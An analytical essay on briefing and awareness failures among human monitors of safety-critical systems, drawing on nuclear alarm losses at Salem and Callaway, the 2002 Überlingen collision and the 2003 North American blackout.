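# Briefing and awareness failures in human monitoring of safety-critical systems

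## What human monitors do and what they need to be told

A monitor is a person whose job is to watch a system and step in when it goes wrong. Monitors include air traffic controllers, power-grid operators, fuel depot staff who watch tanks fill, night nurses, and the people behind the wheel of self-driving test cars. In many of these jobs, machines do most of the minute-to-minute work, and the person is there to handle what the machines cannot. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, because the usual design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

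A monitor needs to know which instruments are working and exactly what she is there to do. Accident records include many people who did not know one or the other. The obvious remedy is to tell them, but it is still unclear how much harm that prevents.

Routine monitoring in a nuclear control room relies on annunciators, labelled windows that light up and sound a tone when a plant reading leaves its normal range. An operator hears the tone, reads the window, checks the related gauges and corrects the fault while it is still small. Ibarra (1993), in *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes catching abnormalities early as the annunciators' main use. After a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown), so many windows light at once that operators turn to the safety-grade instruments instead.

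A reviewer is a monitor who checks some or all of an automated system's outputs, before or after they take effect. For example, an insurance company might have a language model draft its replies to claimants. An employee reads each draft and can send, edit or discard it. A second program flags drafts that seem to contain a wrong policy figure, and she checks those most carefully. Much like the reactor operator, she goes through long runs in which nothing is wrong, has a device that alerts her to problems, and is the only one who can catch the few that the device misses.

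### Not knowing the equipment, not knowing the job

A safeguard is a device, alarm or procedure meant to prevent or reveal a dangerous state. A degraded component is an instrument or safeguard that works partly, wrongly or not at all. Some degraded components are easy to spot, such as a gauge with a cracked face. A silent failure is a degradation that produces no signal that it has happened.

On 13 December 1992, the overhead alarms for Unit 2 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey stopped updating for about an hour and a half. According to the NRC (1993), the most likely cause was that someone on shift typed the wrong keys at a workstation while a panel switch was in the wrong position, which left the alarm computer waiting for commands that never came. The system gave no indication that it had failed, and nobody had trained the operators to check routinely that it was running. The absence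 of new alarms looked the same as normal operation. The failure had no safety consequences.

A briefing means telling a monitor, in speech or writing, the state of the system and what it requires of her. A handover is the transfer of responsibility and information from one monitor or shift to the next. Responsibility and information usually pass together, but a monitor can hand over responsibility without passing on everything she knows about the system. An assigned duty is whatever a monitor is responsible for watching, deciding or doing.

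A monitor may therefore be unaware of the state of the equipment or of her own duties. She may know that an alarm is dead but not realise that watching the gauge has become her job. Or she may know that she must watch the gauge if the alarm fails, but never do so because she does not know that it has failed.

The NRC's *Callaway Loss of Annunciators Event* (1992) reconstructs a night at the Callaway plant in Missouri when both happened. About 76 alarm windows lit up together on the evening of 16 October 1992, while the reactor was at full power. The crew checked that nothing in the plant had caused the alarms and suspected a power supply. The next shift took over at 11 p.m. The outgoing supervisor passed on a caution from an old work order that the crew should declare an Alert, a formal emergency level, if all four power supplies to the alarm contacts failed. At 1 a.m. a short circuit during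 the repair blew the fuses on all four.

About 360 windows lit. The new supervisor went to ask what had happened, heard that the technicians had "blown some fuses", and did not ask which. He and his technical adviser thought the lit windows were broken and the dark ones still worked, so they concluded that half the system was working when none of it was. He knew his duty, including the wording of the caution, but not the fact that triggered it. An hour later the technicians replaced the fuses, and the crew ran a lamp test, which they took as proof that the alarms worked. The supervisor signed off the repair while 163 alarms were still not working. Two days later, engineers reading plant data discovered that the whole system had been lost.

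The same night, after the fuses blew, nobody called the two managers who had asked to be called if anything changed. The outgoing supervisor had passed on their request aloud, but nobody had written it in the turnover log. The plant also had no procedure or training for losing its alarms, so nobody had decided what extra monitoring the loss required. The two reactor operators walked their panels more often on their own initiative, though not continuously. The inspectors found that the plant never approached a safety limit.

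### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) treats it as one form of misuse of automation, an uncritical reliance that overlooks the system's limits. Because the standard is the failure rate, an operator who seldom double-checks an alarm that almost never fails may be dividing his time sensibly. An operator who relies on a dead alarm also need not be complacent if nobody has told him it is dead, since he may be checking often enough for the alarm he believes he has. The Callaway inspectors listed complacency among the root causes, but the operators there were checking their panels more often than usual and were wrong about what the panels meant.

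Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. The term comes from research on decision aids, programs that offer a diagnosis or recommend an action. Manzey and colleagues point out that it covers different behaviours. One person sees a gauge that contradicts the program and sides with the program anyway. Another never checks the gauge, which is also called complacency. They add that a person may also look at the gauge without taking in the reading. Telling monitors that the program has been making mistakes might get them to check the gauge, but it is less clear that it would change how they weigh the reading.

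An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The insurance reviewer makes one when she sends out a letter with a wrong figure that the checking program did not flag. The term does not specify why she missed it. She may have been complacent, overloaded, or unaware that the program had been off since Tuesday.

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the program flags a correct figure and the reviewer changes it. The program must be on to give this advice, so telling the reviewer when it is off does not prevent this error. She needs to know that the program is unreliable while it is on. This is harder to explain in a briefing, because "sometimes wrong" does not tell her which flags to distrust.

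### What a briefing is worth: an illustrative calculation

Suppose an alarm catches 95% of faults, and the monitor catches 60% when she scans the instruments actively but 10% when she relies on the alarm to alert her. These figures are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that she and the alarm miss faults independently. While the alarm works she relies on it, and together they miss 5% × 90% = 4.5% of faults. Suppose also that the alarm is dead 2% of the time. During that time she misses 90% of faults if nobody tells her the alarm is dead, because she still relies on it, and 40% if somebody does, because she scans.

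| | Share of time | Missed, monitor not told | Missed, monitor told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm working | 98% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Alarm dead | 2% | 90% | 40% |
| Overall | 100% | about 6.2% | about 5.2% |

The briefing improves the overall result by only one percentage point, but it cuts misses by more than half when the alarm is not working. Those periods make up 2% of the time and account for 29% of the uninformed monitor's missed faults.

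Let *d* be the share of faults that arrive while the alarm is dead, *s* her catch rate when scanning, and *r* her catch rate when relying on the alarm. The briefing lets her catch an additional *d* × (*s* − *r*) of all faults, here 0.02 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.01. If the dead alarm was her only view of the fault, scanning finds nothing extra, so *s* falls to *r* and the briefing gains nothing. If other work leaves her free to scan only half the time, the gain halves. **A briefing helps only if the monitor has another way to detect the fault and the time to use it.** It must also tell her that scanning is now her job, or her catch rate may stay at 10% even though she knows the alarm is dead.

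Reactors running at power seem to meet the first requirement. Ibarra found that crews who know of an alarm loss usually take compensating measures and rely on other indications, and the NRC inspectors at Salem saw operators handle several simulated events well without the overhead alarms. Shutdown is more worrying because more than half of the alarm losses in Ibarra's data occurred at shutdown or low power, when many automatic functions are out of service and people must perform them by hand.

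The tighter constraint is how long a monitor can stay attentive. On the invented figures, a monitor who scanned constantly, whether or not the alarm worked, would miss only about 2.8% of faults. That would beat any briefing, but people cannot keep it up. In a passage that the blog commentary *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes, Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch over a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. It is less certain how closely real control rooms resemble those studies. Roth, who studied operators at two Canadian nuclear plants, calls the resemblance a common assumption about normal operation. A briefing is valuable partly because it tells the monitor when to watch closely, since she cannot do so all day. Her 60% would probably fall if the alarm stayed out of service for a whole shift. Callaway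 took 25 hours to restore its alarms fully, and the inspectors faulted the plant for not putting extra operators on the panels.

Somebody must also know about the failure before they can brief anyone on it. During a silent failure nobody does, so the formula helps only in the part of the outage that remains after discovery. At Salem that was about two minutes out of ninety.

The invented 2% is far too high for American reactor alarms in general. Ibarra counted about 0.14 substantial losses of alarms or computers per reactor-year and put the average alarm loss at two hours, or roughly 0.003% of the time. But *d* is a share of faults, not of time, and faults and alarm failures can have a common cause. A plant that loses its outside electricity supply may lose power to its alarms at the same moment. On Ibarra's figures, about 2.5% of such power losses coincided with an alarm loss, which is close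 to 2%, although that estimate rests on two events in 800 reactor-years.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

Incident reports are very good at explaining how monitoring failures happen. An experimenter would be unlikely to think of a crew that assumes dark alarm windows are working and then runs a lamp test that seems to confirm the mistake. The Callaway inspectors had the logs, the work orders and access to the people involved, so they could trace the misunderstanding almost minute by minute. Investigators of the 2003 North American blackout, in which grid operators did not know that their alarms had failed, worked in similar detail.

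Cases such as Callaway and Salem are not a representative sample, because investigators go where something has gone wrong or nearly has. Of the 110 losses that Ibarra assembled from several databases for January 1985 to March 1993, plants had described only 20 in formal event reports. He also reviewed 319 reports of reactor trips from 1991 and 1992 and found none that operators would have prevented if a failed alarm window had been working.

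Investigators also know the outcome, and Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes how this affects their accounts. They pick fragments from a long, messy stretch of work and arrange them into a path toward the outcome. They list what people could have done to avoid it, which does not explain what people did. They also treat data that were physically available as data that someone busy with the task could have observed. The Callaway supervisor failed to ask *which* fuses, a question that is obvious in hindsight. At one in the morning, he was looking at a half-lit panel, from which he could reasonably conclude that the system was half broken.

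Dekker also notes that mismatches between procedure and practice are not unique to mishaps. If sloppy handovers are common, investigators will find one before most accidents whether or not it contributed. Reiman and Rollenhagen use the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" to describe how prior models shape an investigation's results. Anyone who searches accident reports for uninformed monitors should therefore expect to find many.

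The reports have no comparison group. To measure how much ignorance adds to the danger, we would need to know how often uninformed monitors come to no harm and how informed monitors fare in the same situations. Ibarra's count comes closer than most because it includes losses after which nothing happened. However, he notes that some crews were unaware of the loss without saying how many, and says he has no specific insight into how their unawareness might affect risk.

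In December 1992 the NRC's commissioners asked whether any method could calculate the difference in operator performance with and without alarms, and the staff replied the following June that they knew of none. Ibarra instead calculated a bound. An average plant tripped about twice a year, and only four trips in 800 reactor-years, or about one trip in 400, coincided with an alarm loss. Operators without alarms would therefore have to be about 400 times more likely to damage the core before those rare trips added as much risk as all the ordinary ones. This is reassuring about reactors at power, but it leaves out shutdown and does not show how much more likely core damage actually is without alarms. Measuring that requires a controlled comparison, such as the laboratory experiments on complacency, in which the experimenter decides what each monitor knows.

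## Überlingen, 2002: an air traffic controller working without his collision alert

The alarm losses at Salem and Callaway hurt nobody. On 1 July 2002 an air traffic controller in Zurich lost an alarm on a night when he turned out to need it. At 21:35:32 a Russian Tupolev Tu-154, flying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, collided with a Boeing 757 freighter at almost 35,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Everyone on the Tupolev died, and so did the freighter's two pilots. (All times are in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local clocks that summer.)

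The Swiss air navigation company Skyguide controlled that stretch of German airspace from its Zurich centre. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) led the inquiry and interviewed the controller four times. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the controller's last minutes handling the two aircraft almost second by second from radar, radio and cockpit recordings.

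### The radar picture and the two alerts

In normal operation, Zurich's main radar computer matched each radar echo to its flight plan and labelled the symbol on the screen with the flight's callsign. When that picture was unavailable, the controller worked in fallback mode, using a picture drawn by a separate computer. This computer had no link to the flight plans, so he had to match symbols to flights by hand. Zurich's manual also required aircraft at the same height to be at least 7 nautical miles apart in fallback mode, instead of the normal 5.

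The main computer also ran a visual and an audible conflict alert. The visual alert appeared on the radar screen 120 seconds before two aircraft were due to come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other without enough height between them. The audible alert, a loudspeaker message of "conflict, conflict", played once when they were already that close. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at a little over 700 knots, so at 6.5 nautical miles they were roughly half a minute from collision. The BFU considered the audible alert of little use at such speeds.

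If the main computer fails, fallback mode provides neither the visual nor the audible alert. On the night of the accident, technicians had only disconnected the computer from the controllers' screens. It kept running and had its own line to the loudspeaker, so the audible alert still worked. This was confusing enough that the aviation news site FlightGlobal, covering the final report, described the conflict alert as simply down for maintenance.

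### What the maintenance removed

Skyguide wanted to redraw the sectors of its upper airspace. The work was due to start at 21:00 and last about six hours, and the technicians came into the control room at about 21:10.

| Time | What the controller lost | What he still had |
|---|---|---|
| 21:13 | The normal radar mode | Fallback mode |
| By 21:18 | Automatic matching of flight plans, and the visual alert | Matching by hand, and the audible alert |
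| After 21:23 | Direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres | A backup telephone system, which developed a fault |

The controller had agreed to these changes. When the technicians asked to put his workstation into fallback mode, he knew of no reason to object. Like most of the Zurich controllers the BFU interviewed, he did not fully know which functions the mode disabled. He at first refused to release the telephones because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager, who looked after the centre's technical systems, asked again. He said the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and the backup was available, and the controller agreed. The estimate was right, but the system manager could not have known that the backup would fail.

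The controller's consent protected him only as far as he understood what he was giving up. He hesitated over the telephones because he knew what he needed them for, but he did not object to losing the visual alert, apparently because he did not realise that it was part of the request.

The controller's screens showed an unavailable radar mode in red, but nothing indicated that the visual alert was off. For him this was a silent failure, even though the technicians had caused it on purpose and several of them were standing in the room. Unlike at Salem, where nobody knew that the alarms had stopped, the support staff in Zurich knew about the disconnection, but the controller did not grasp what it meant. The same gap between support staff and operators recurs in the 2003 blackout.

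### The briefing, document by document

Skyguide issued two official instructions about the change, numbered Z 2002-022 and Z 2002-024. They set out the new sectors and the procedures controllers would follow once the work was complete, but did not list the work itself or its effects on the workstations during the night shift. Copies were available in the briefing room and at the supervisor's workstation.

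A memorandum dated 25 June listed the affected systems and said that controllers would have to work in fallback mode. It did not say that they would lose the visual alert and the automatic matching. A controller who knew fallback mode thoroughly could have worked this out, but few knew it that well, because the centre did not regularly train controllers in it and had no suitable guidance on it. The memorandum also did not mention the direct telephone lines.

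The supervisor, who went off duty at about 21:00, told the controllers in general terms that technicians would be working on the control room's systems. He left the specifics to the system manager because he thought explaining them was the system manager's job. The system manager briefed the controllers before the work began but did not explain what disconnecting the main radar computer would involve. Nobody told the neighbouring centres in Munich and Karlsruhe about the work. Zurich's manual required somebody to warn them about the telephones but did not assign the task to anyone.

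Neither controller had read the papers, although their roster set aside ten minutes a day for such reading. The BFU thought this made little difference, since the papers did not describe the effects on the equipment. It also pointed out that a complete notice would not have reached them, because neither man looked at the board. They did hear the spoken briefings, so one extra sentence there about those effects would have helped most.

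The controller may already have known what that sentence would have told him. The BFU states in its analysis and findings that he did not know the visual alert was unavailable, but writes in its summary that he remembered this only later, which suggests that he had once learned it. He did remember that fallback mode called for 7 miles of separation. If the summary is right, he needed only to be reminded about the alert, which a briefing can also do.

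### Who was there to help

The supervisor and the system manager normally went home at about 21:00, and the night controllers took over part of their work. As extra support on the night of the maintenance, Skyguide rostered a system manager, and the centre's management sent a coordinator to deal with both controllers and technicians. The coordinator stayed close to the controller's workstation the whole time. In its findings, the BFU also listed a third person, a controller assigned to support the technicians.

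Nobody told the controller what the support staff were there to do. He took the coordinator for another technician, and he assumed that the system manager's shift had ended on schedule and that he had taken over the system manager's job. The coordinator was prepared to act for him if asked, but no directive defined the role, and the controller was unlikely to ask for help he did not know he had. The support staff understood their task as the maintenance and did not think it was their job to watch how he was coping.

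When the backup telephone failed, the system manager could have suggested an alternative. The emergency manual listed a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk, but the controller did not know that, and the assistant who did know about the phone never mentioned it. Assistants handled routine coordination and had no authority to direct traffic. They told the investigators they kept out of operational questions because some controllers regarded comments as overstepping.

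The second controller was resting in the lounge. Zurich had once rostered three controllers at night so that two could work while the third took a break. It later cut the number to two, but controllers kept taking long breaks, which management knew about and tolerated. The second controller had left at about 21:15, two minutes after the workstations went into fallback mode. The lounge was out of earshot, so anyone who wanted him back had to telephone.

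The remaining controller now worked as both planner, comparing flight data to spot conflicts in advance, and executive controller, talking to the aircraft. He was also standing in as supervisor, a role for which he had no training. Normally the supervisor would have decided that a single controller was no longer enough, but that night he had to make that decision himself, and he was too busy to see that he needed help.

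### The last five minutes

The Boeing's crew had first called Zurich at 21:21:50 and asked to climb. The controller cleared them to 36,000 feet at 21:26:36, and they levelled off there at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called in at the same height. The two aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart and converging at right angles. The paper strips on which the controller tracked each flight showed no common crossing point, so he could have found the conflict only by also looking at the radar picture, and he did not notice it there.

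The controller was busy with a delayed Airbus A320 on its way to Friedrichshafen. Its approach used a different radio frequency, so he had to roll his chair to the next workstation, where the radar screen was set to another scale. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup telephone, discussed other ways of passing the message, and then decided to ask the Airbus crew to call the airport themselves. Zurich's manual required an approach controller to give such a flight his unrestricted attention. The BFU inferred from this that the situation needed at least two controllers.

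At 21:34:49 he told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry. They did not answer, so he repeated the instruction 14 seconds later. He added that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, but it was actually at their ten o'clock. He saw the Tupolev start down, believed he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had been calling him.

### What the visual alert would have changed

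The recorded times make it possible to check how much the missing alert mattered.

| Time | Event | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:00 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich | 2 min 32 s |
| 21:33:24 | The conflict alert goes off in Karlsruhe | 2 min 8 s |
| 21:33:36 | Karlsruhe starts telephoning Zurich | 1 min 56 s |
| 21:33:49 | Last chance for a routine descent instruction | 1 min 43 s |
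| 21:34:49 | The actual instruction | 43 s |
| 21:35:00 | The audible alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody hears it | 32 s |

The first time is calculated by subtracting 120 seconds from the time of the audible alert. The 21:33:49 deadline for the instruction to descend comes from the BFU. The Tupolev had to be 1,000 feet lower by 21:34:56, when the horizontal distance between the aircraft fell below 7 miles. That descent takes a minute at a normal rate, which leaves about seven seconds to speak the instruction.

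The controller would therefore have had 49 seconds to see the alert, understand it and speak. The BFU concluded that this was ample time, which seems right. In Karlsruhe, where the alert was working, the controller was trying to reach Zurich 12 seconds after it activated. At the same pace, the Zurich controller would have acted by about 21:33:12. This assumes he would have noticed a warning on his radar while struggling with a broken telephone, but it would have appeared on both his screens, and he was using one to guide the Airbus.

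Even a slow reaction might have prevented the collision, because 21:33:49 was only the deadline for keeping the aircraft the prescribed distance apart. The BFU judged that even the instruction the controller gave, one minute late, would have averted the collision if the aircraft's own avoidance systems had not reacted.

The maintenance had removed both the controller's own alert and the telephone connection through which the neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe, where the alert was working, could have warned him. Karlsruhe tried Zurich eleven times and heard first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. If the first call had gone through, it would have left 13 seconds for a routine instruction, and rather longer for a hurried one.

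The direct lines were working again at 21:34:37. Four calls came in before the collision, three of them from Karlsruhe, and the controller answered none. He was talking to the Tupolev for part of that time, but the BFU thought he very probably also ignored the ringing because nobody had reported that the lines were back in service.

### What knowing about the loss might have changed

A briefing would not have brought the alert back. It could only have changed what people did without it.

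The colleague might have stayed in the control room if he had been warned before he left at about 21:15. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, later commissioned a review of the German investigation. Johnson (2004) conjectures in the resulting *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* that the colleague might not have gone to the lounge if he had known, for instance, about the telephone interruption. That is plausible, but the long break was a habit of many years, traffic was light, and neither man knew that a late Airbus was coming. If they had heard only that the alert was off, they might well have kept to their routine. A supervisor's instruction that both stay until the technicians had finished would have been more reliable.

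The controller might also have scanned his radar more deliberately. Like the reactor crews, he had another way to detect the problem, since the screen for the whole airspace showed both aircraft with their heights. He had 3 minutes and 38 seconds between the Tupolev's first call and the 21:33:49 deadline. The telephone took up much of that time, but the BFU thought that one controller could in general have handled those three aircraft safely. One look at the two height readings before he started dialling would have been enough, and he would have had more reason to take it if he had known that no warning would flash up.

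Or he might have spaced the aircraft more cautiously from the start. The Tupolev's strip already provided for a descent to 35,000 feet later on its route, so he could have ordered that descent on first contact with almost no drawback. The BFU holds that a controller should not handle traffic differently according to whether the visual alert is available, which is a reasonable standard for training. But it also allows that a controller who knows the alert is missing may plan more conservatively, and that is probably closer to how controllers behave.

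A working alert would very probably have prevented the collision. If the controller had known that the alert was unavailable, that might also have prevented it, most plausibly if he had known early enough to keep a second person in the room.

### Contradictory instructions in the cockpits

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground equipment, so a late instruction from the ground was not fatal by itself. TCAS tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the crew about traffic on a conflicting path. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

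At 21:34:56, just as the controller finished telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, the Tupolev received an advisory to climb and the Boeing received one to descend. The Boeing's captain complied at once. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned function on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

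According to Eurocontrol simulations, the advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. Either solution could have worked, and the collision came from mixing the two. The system did not transmit its advisories to the ground, so the controller could learn of them only by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs at 21:35:19, when the frequency became free, but he missed the report because the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. His screen did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

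The Tupolev's crew were also unsure what they were supposed to do. Their manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. International Civil Aviation Organization documents did not make clear whether the controller or the advisory took priority. The pilots had attended a course on the system but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU named the incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause of the accident. A crew who knew that the advisory came first would probably have climbed, which limits how much of the disaster can be attributed to the Zurich briefing.

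### Staffing or risk assessment

The BFU listed two systemic causes on the Zurich side, both about staffing, and did not list the missing briefing. Skyguide's management did not ensure that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night, and it tolerated the custom of one controller resting while the other worked.

Johnson noticed that one of the investigators' recommendations, on planning and announcing maintenance, matched none of the causes they had named. He worked back through the evidence using Events and Causal Factors analysis, in which the analyst charts events and the conditions that made them more likely, and asks of each one whether the accident could have happened without it. He traced the accident beyond the colleague's absence to the planning of the maintenance work. Skyguide's safety policy, adopted in October 2001, required it to assess how changes to its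 systems would affect safety. But its Centre of Competence, the unit responsible for risk management, never heard about the new sectors, so its risk manager could not assess them.

The BFU recorded this failure in both its analysis and its findings, so Johnson goes too far when he writes at one point that the German investigators never explicitly considered it. He and the BFU actually disagree about how much weight to give it. Johnson thinks thin staffing became dangerous because it coincided with major changes to the equipment. He warns that too many people in a quiet control room can also lead to boredom and complacency, so he would rather have managers identify the nights that need extra people and then tell the staff that those people are there. He would also have managers consider the combined effect of losing several systems, since losing the telephones matters more when the radar functions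 are gone too.

There are good reasons for the emphasis on staffing. An assessor could easily have failed to foresee the backup telephone's fault and the late Airbus, but a second controller would have helped whatever went wrong. In May 2001 the same controller, also working a sector alone, had let two aircraft come too close together, and the BFU noted that in both cases nobody was there to catch the error. Skyguide's written rules for single-controller work by day required a supervisor to look in frequently and made help available from a neighbouring sector, but the night shift had neither.

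Johnson has the better argument on the narrower question of briefing. The roster did provide two controllers, but nobody had given them a reason for both to stay. Somebody had to work out how the maintenance would affect the controllers' work before anybody could tell them. The memorandum listed systems, but a controller needs to know the effects, and "no visual alert" is more useful to him than the name of a disconnected computer. Johnson concedes that no experiment can show that an assessment would have uncovered the hazards.

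### Notice of maintenance and relief checklists

In July 2003 the BFU recommended that the Swiss regulator require a procedure for maintenance on air traffic control systems. The procedure was to state the operational effects of the work and the backups that remained, divide responsibilities between technical and operational staff, plan reserve personnel, and give controllers timely notice. Both technicians and controllers were to use checklists. The BFU also recommended having at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with additional people to cover breaks and, where necessary, approaches to Friedrichshafen. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, and that it now used three controllers for the job one man had been doing.

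In May 2004 the investigators also recommended that workstations indicate when the conflict alert has failed or is unavailable, and that the audible warning sound until the controller acknowledges it. An indicator is probably a better remedy for this gap than a briefing, because it does not depend on a tired supervisor remembering to mention the alert at the end of his shift.

Much else that the controller lacked would not fit on an indicator. The BFU wrote that the handover briefing should have covered out-of-the-ordinary scheduled work, its operational hazards and any other unusual factors. A relief checklist turns such a list into items that the outgoing and incoming controllers go through together. At 21:15, when the colleague handed over his share of the work, an illustrative version might have looked like this:

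| Item on the checklist | What happened that night |
|---|---|
| The visual alert is off, so look for conflicts yourself | Neither spoken briefing made this clear |
| The direct telephones will go off soon, and there is a mobile at the supervisor's desk | An assistant knew about the mobile, and the controller did not |
| A system manager and a coordinator are here to support you | Nobody told the controller |
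| Go through the strips for unexpected arrivals | Neither controller knew about the Airbus |
| Both controllers stay until the technicians finish | Nobody suggested it |

The item about arrivals might have helped. A message about the Airbus reached Zurich's system at 21:11, and the system probably printed the flight's strip straight afterwards. Investigators could not establish when the controller first looked at it. If the two controllers had read through the strips together at 21:15, they might have noticed the Airbus, which later took up most of his attention, and they could have reconsidered the break.

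The collision happened about twenty minutes after the controller began working the whole airspace alone. Testing whether controllers make more errors soon after taking over a position, and whether a checklist reduces them, would require error counts by time since the handover, from units with and without the checklist. Even a good checklist would not have revealed the fault in the backup telephone, which nobody discovered until the controller tried to call Friedrichshafen.

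## The 2003 blackout: operators who did not know their alarms had failed

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the Midwest and Northeast of the United States and in Ontario lost power. Some American customers waited four days to get it back, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble started in northern Ohio, on lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy. The alarms in its control room stopped working 112 minutes before the failures began to cascade, and for the first 88 of those minutes the operators apparently did not know. They had received no maintenance notices, whereas the controllers at Zurich had at least received incomplete ones before the Überlingen collision.

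Two inquiries reconstructed the afternoon. One produced the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), written for both governments. The other produced NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, which came out three months later. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Council, was an industry body that wrote the rules for running the grid but could not enforce them. The two reports largely agree on what happened and differ in places on who knew what. (All times below are Eastern Daylight Time.)

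### What grid operators watch

A grid operator has to keep generation equal to demand, hold voltages within limits and avoid overloading any line. Under a rule called N-1, the operator must also keep the grid able to lose any single line or power plant without a cascade, in which each failure overloads something else and causes another. After one loss, the operator has 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it can survive another.

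Her readings come through an energy management system, a set of computers that collect data from substations and display it on her screens. Nobody could watch all the readings at once, so a program in the system called the alarm processor checks them and alerts her when a line switches off or a voltage leaves its range. A state estimator combines the available measurements with a mathematical model of the network to estimate voltages and power flows throughout it. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to simulate the loss of particular lines or plants and find which losses would overload other equipment.

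FirstEnergy's operators were responsible for their own area. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for 37 such areas, including FirstEnergy's. Its job was to monitor the wider grid and warn local operators of trouble. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that shared some lines with FirstEnergy, had a different coordinator, PJM.

### From the last alarm to the cascade

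The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The company's analysis suggests that the alarm program then got stuck processing a single event. It kept running but never finished, and new readings queued up until they overflowed its memory buffers.

| Time | FirstEnergy's computers | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | |
| 14:20 | Remote consoles in substations start to fail | |
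| 14:27 | | The Star–South Canton line switches off and reconnects |
| 14:41 | The main server fails | |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | |
| 15:05:41 | | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server, and the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32:03 | | The Hanna–Juniper line fails |
| 15:41:35 | | The Star–South Canton line fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator and the support staff discuss the alarm fault | |
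| 16:05:57 | | The Sammis–Star line switches off, and the cascade begins |

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup. The alarm program was still stuck after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Otherwise the system mostly kept collecting accurate readings, and it continued to send them to MISO and AEP. An operator who opened the right display after 15:05 could have seen that the Harding–Chamberlin line was out.

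Each lost line pushed its power onto the others. Starting at 15:39, sixteen smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland failed as well. Once the overloaded Sammis–Star line switched off, operators had almost no chance of stopping the failures from spreading. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

### Eighty-eight minutes

| Period | What the support staff knew | What could have ended the ignorance |
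|---|---|---|
| 14:14–14:54 (40 min) | Some consoles, and later one server, had failed | An automatic check on the alarm program |
| 14:54–15:08 (14 min) | Both servers had failed | A call to the control room |
| 15:08–15:42 (34 min) | The servers were running again, so they thought the problem was over | Testing the alarms with the operators |

For the first 40 minutes nobody seems to have known about the alarm fault. The computers paged the support staff when the consoles failed and again when the main server did. No page went out about the alarms, because FirstEnergy had no program that checked whether the alarm processor was working. For the next 48 minutes the support staff knew that both servers had failed but did not tell the operators. According to NERC, they had no formal procedure for doing so.

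At 15:08 the support staff finished restarting the main server, and its startup checks showed every expected program running, including the alarm program, which was still stuck. The staff believed they had restored everything and did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again. Asking would probably have exposed the fault, because no alarm had arrived for 54 minutes.

Accounts differ on how much the support staff understood about the alarms. FirstEnergy told investigators that the staff did not know until 15:42 that alarm processing was not working. The Task Force reasons that they would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. In NERC's account, the staff understood at 14:54 that everything on the failed server had stopped, but did not realise that the alarms had failed separately 40 minutes earlier.

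These accounts are easier to reconcile if the staff assumed that the alarms had failed with the servers and come back with them at 15:08. Even so, the staff knew that the operators had been without major functions for 14 minutes and did not tell them. The Harding–Chamberlin line failed during that time. A message that some alarms might be missing from those 14 minutes would have given the operators a reason to check what had changed, even if everyone believed the alarms were working again.

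One operator may have known much earlier. The log from the control room's western desk has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, while the eastern desk's log first mentions it at 15:45. Investigators could not tell whether the western operator wrote his entry at the time or added it afterwards. The second seems likelier. At 15:42 he told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that they had "something seriously sick", which sounds like someone who has just found out. (Elsewhere in its report the Task Force has the support staff calling the operators about the alarms, so even the direction of that conversation is uncertain.)

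### Why the silence looked safe

The operators relied on alarms to learn of changes, so they took an absence of alarms to mean that the grid was stable. For 88 minutes, nothing in the alarm system showed them that they could no longer assume this.

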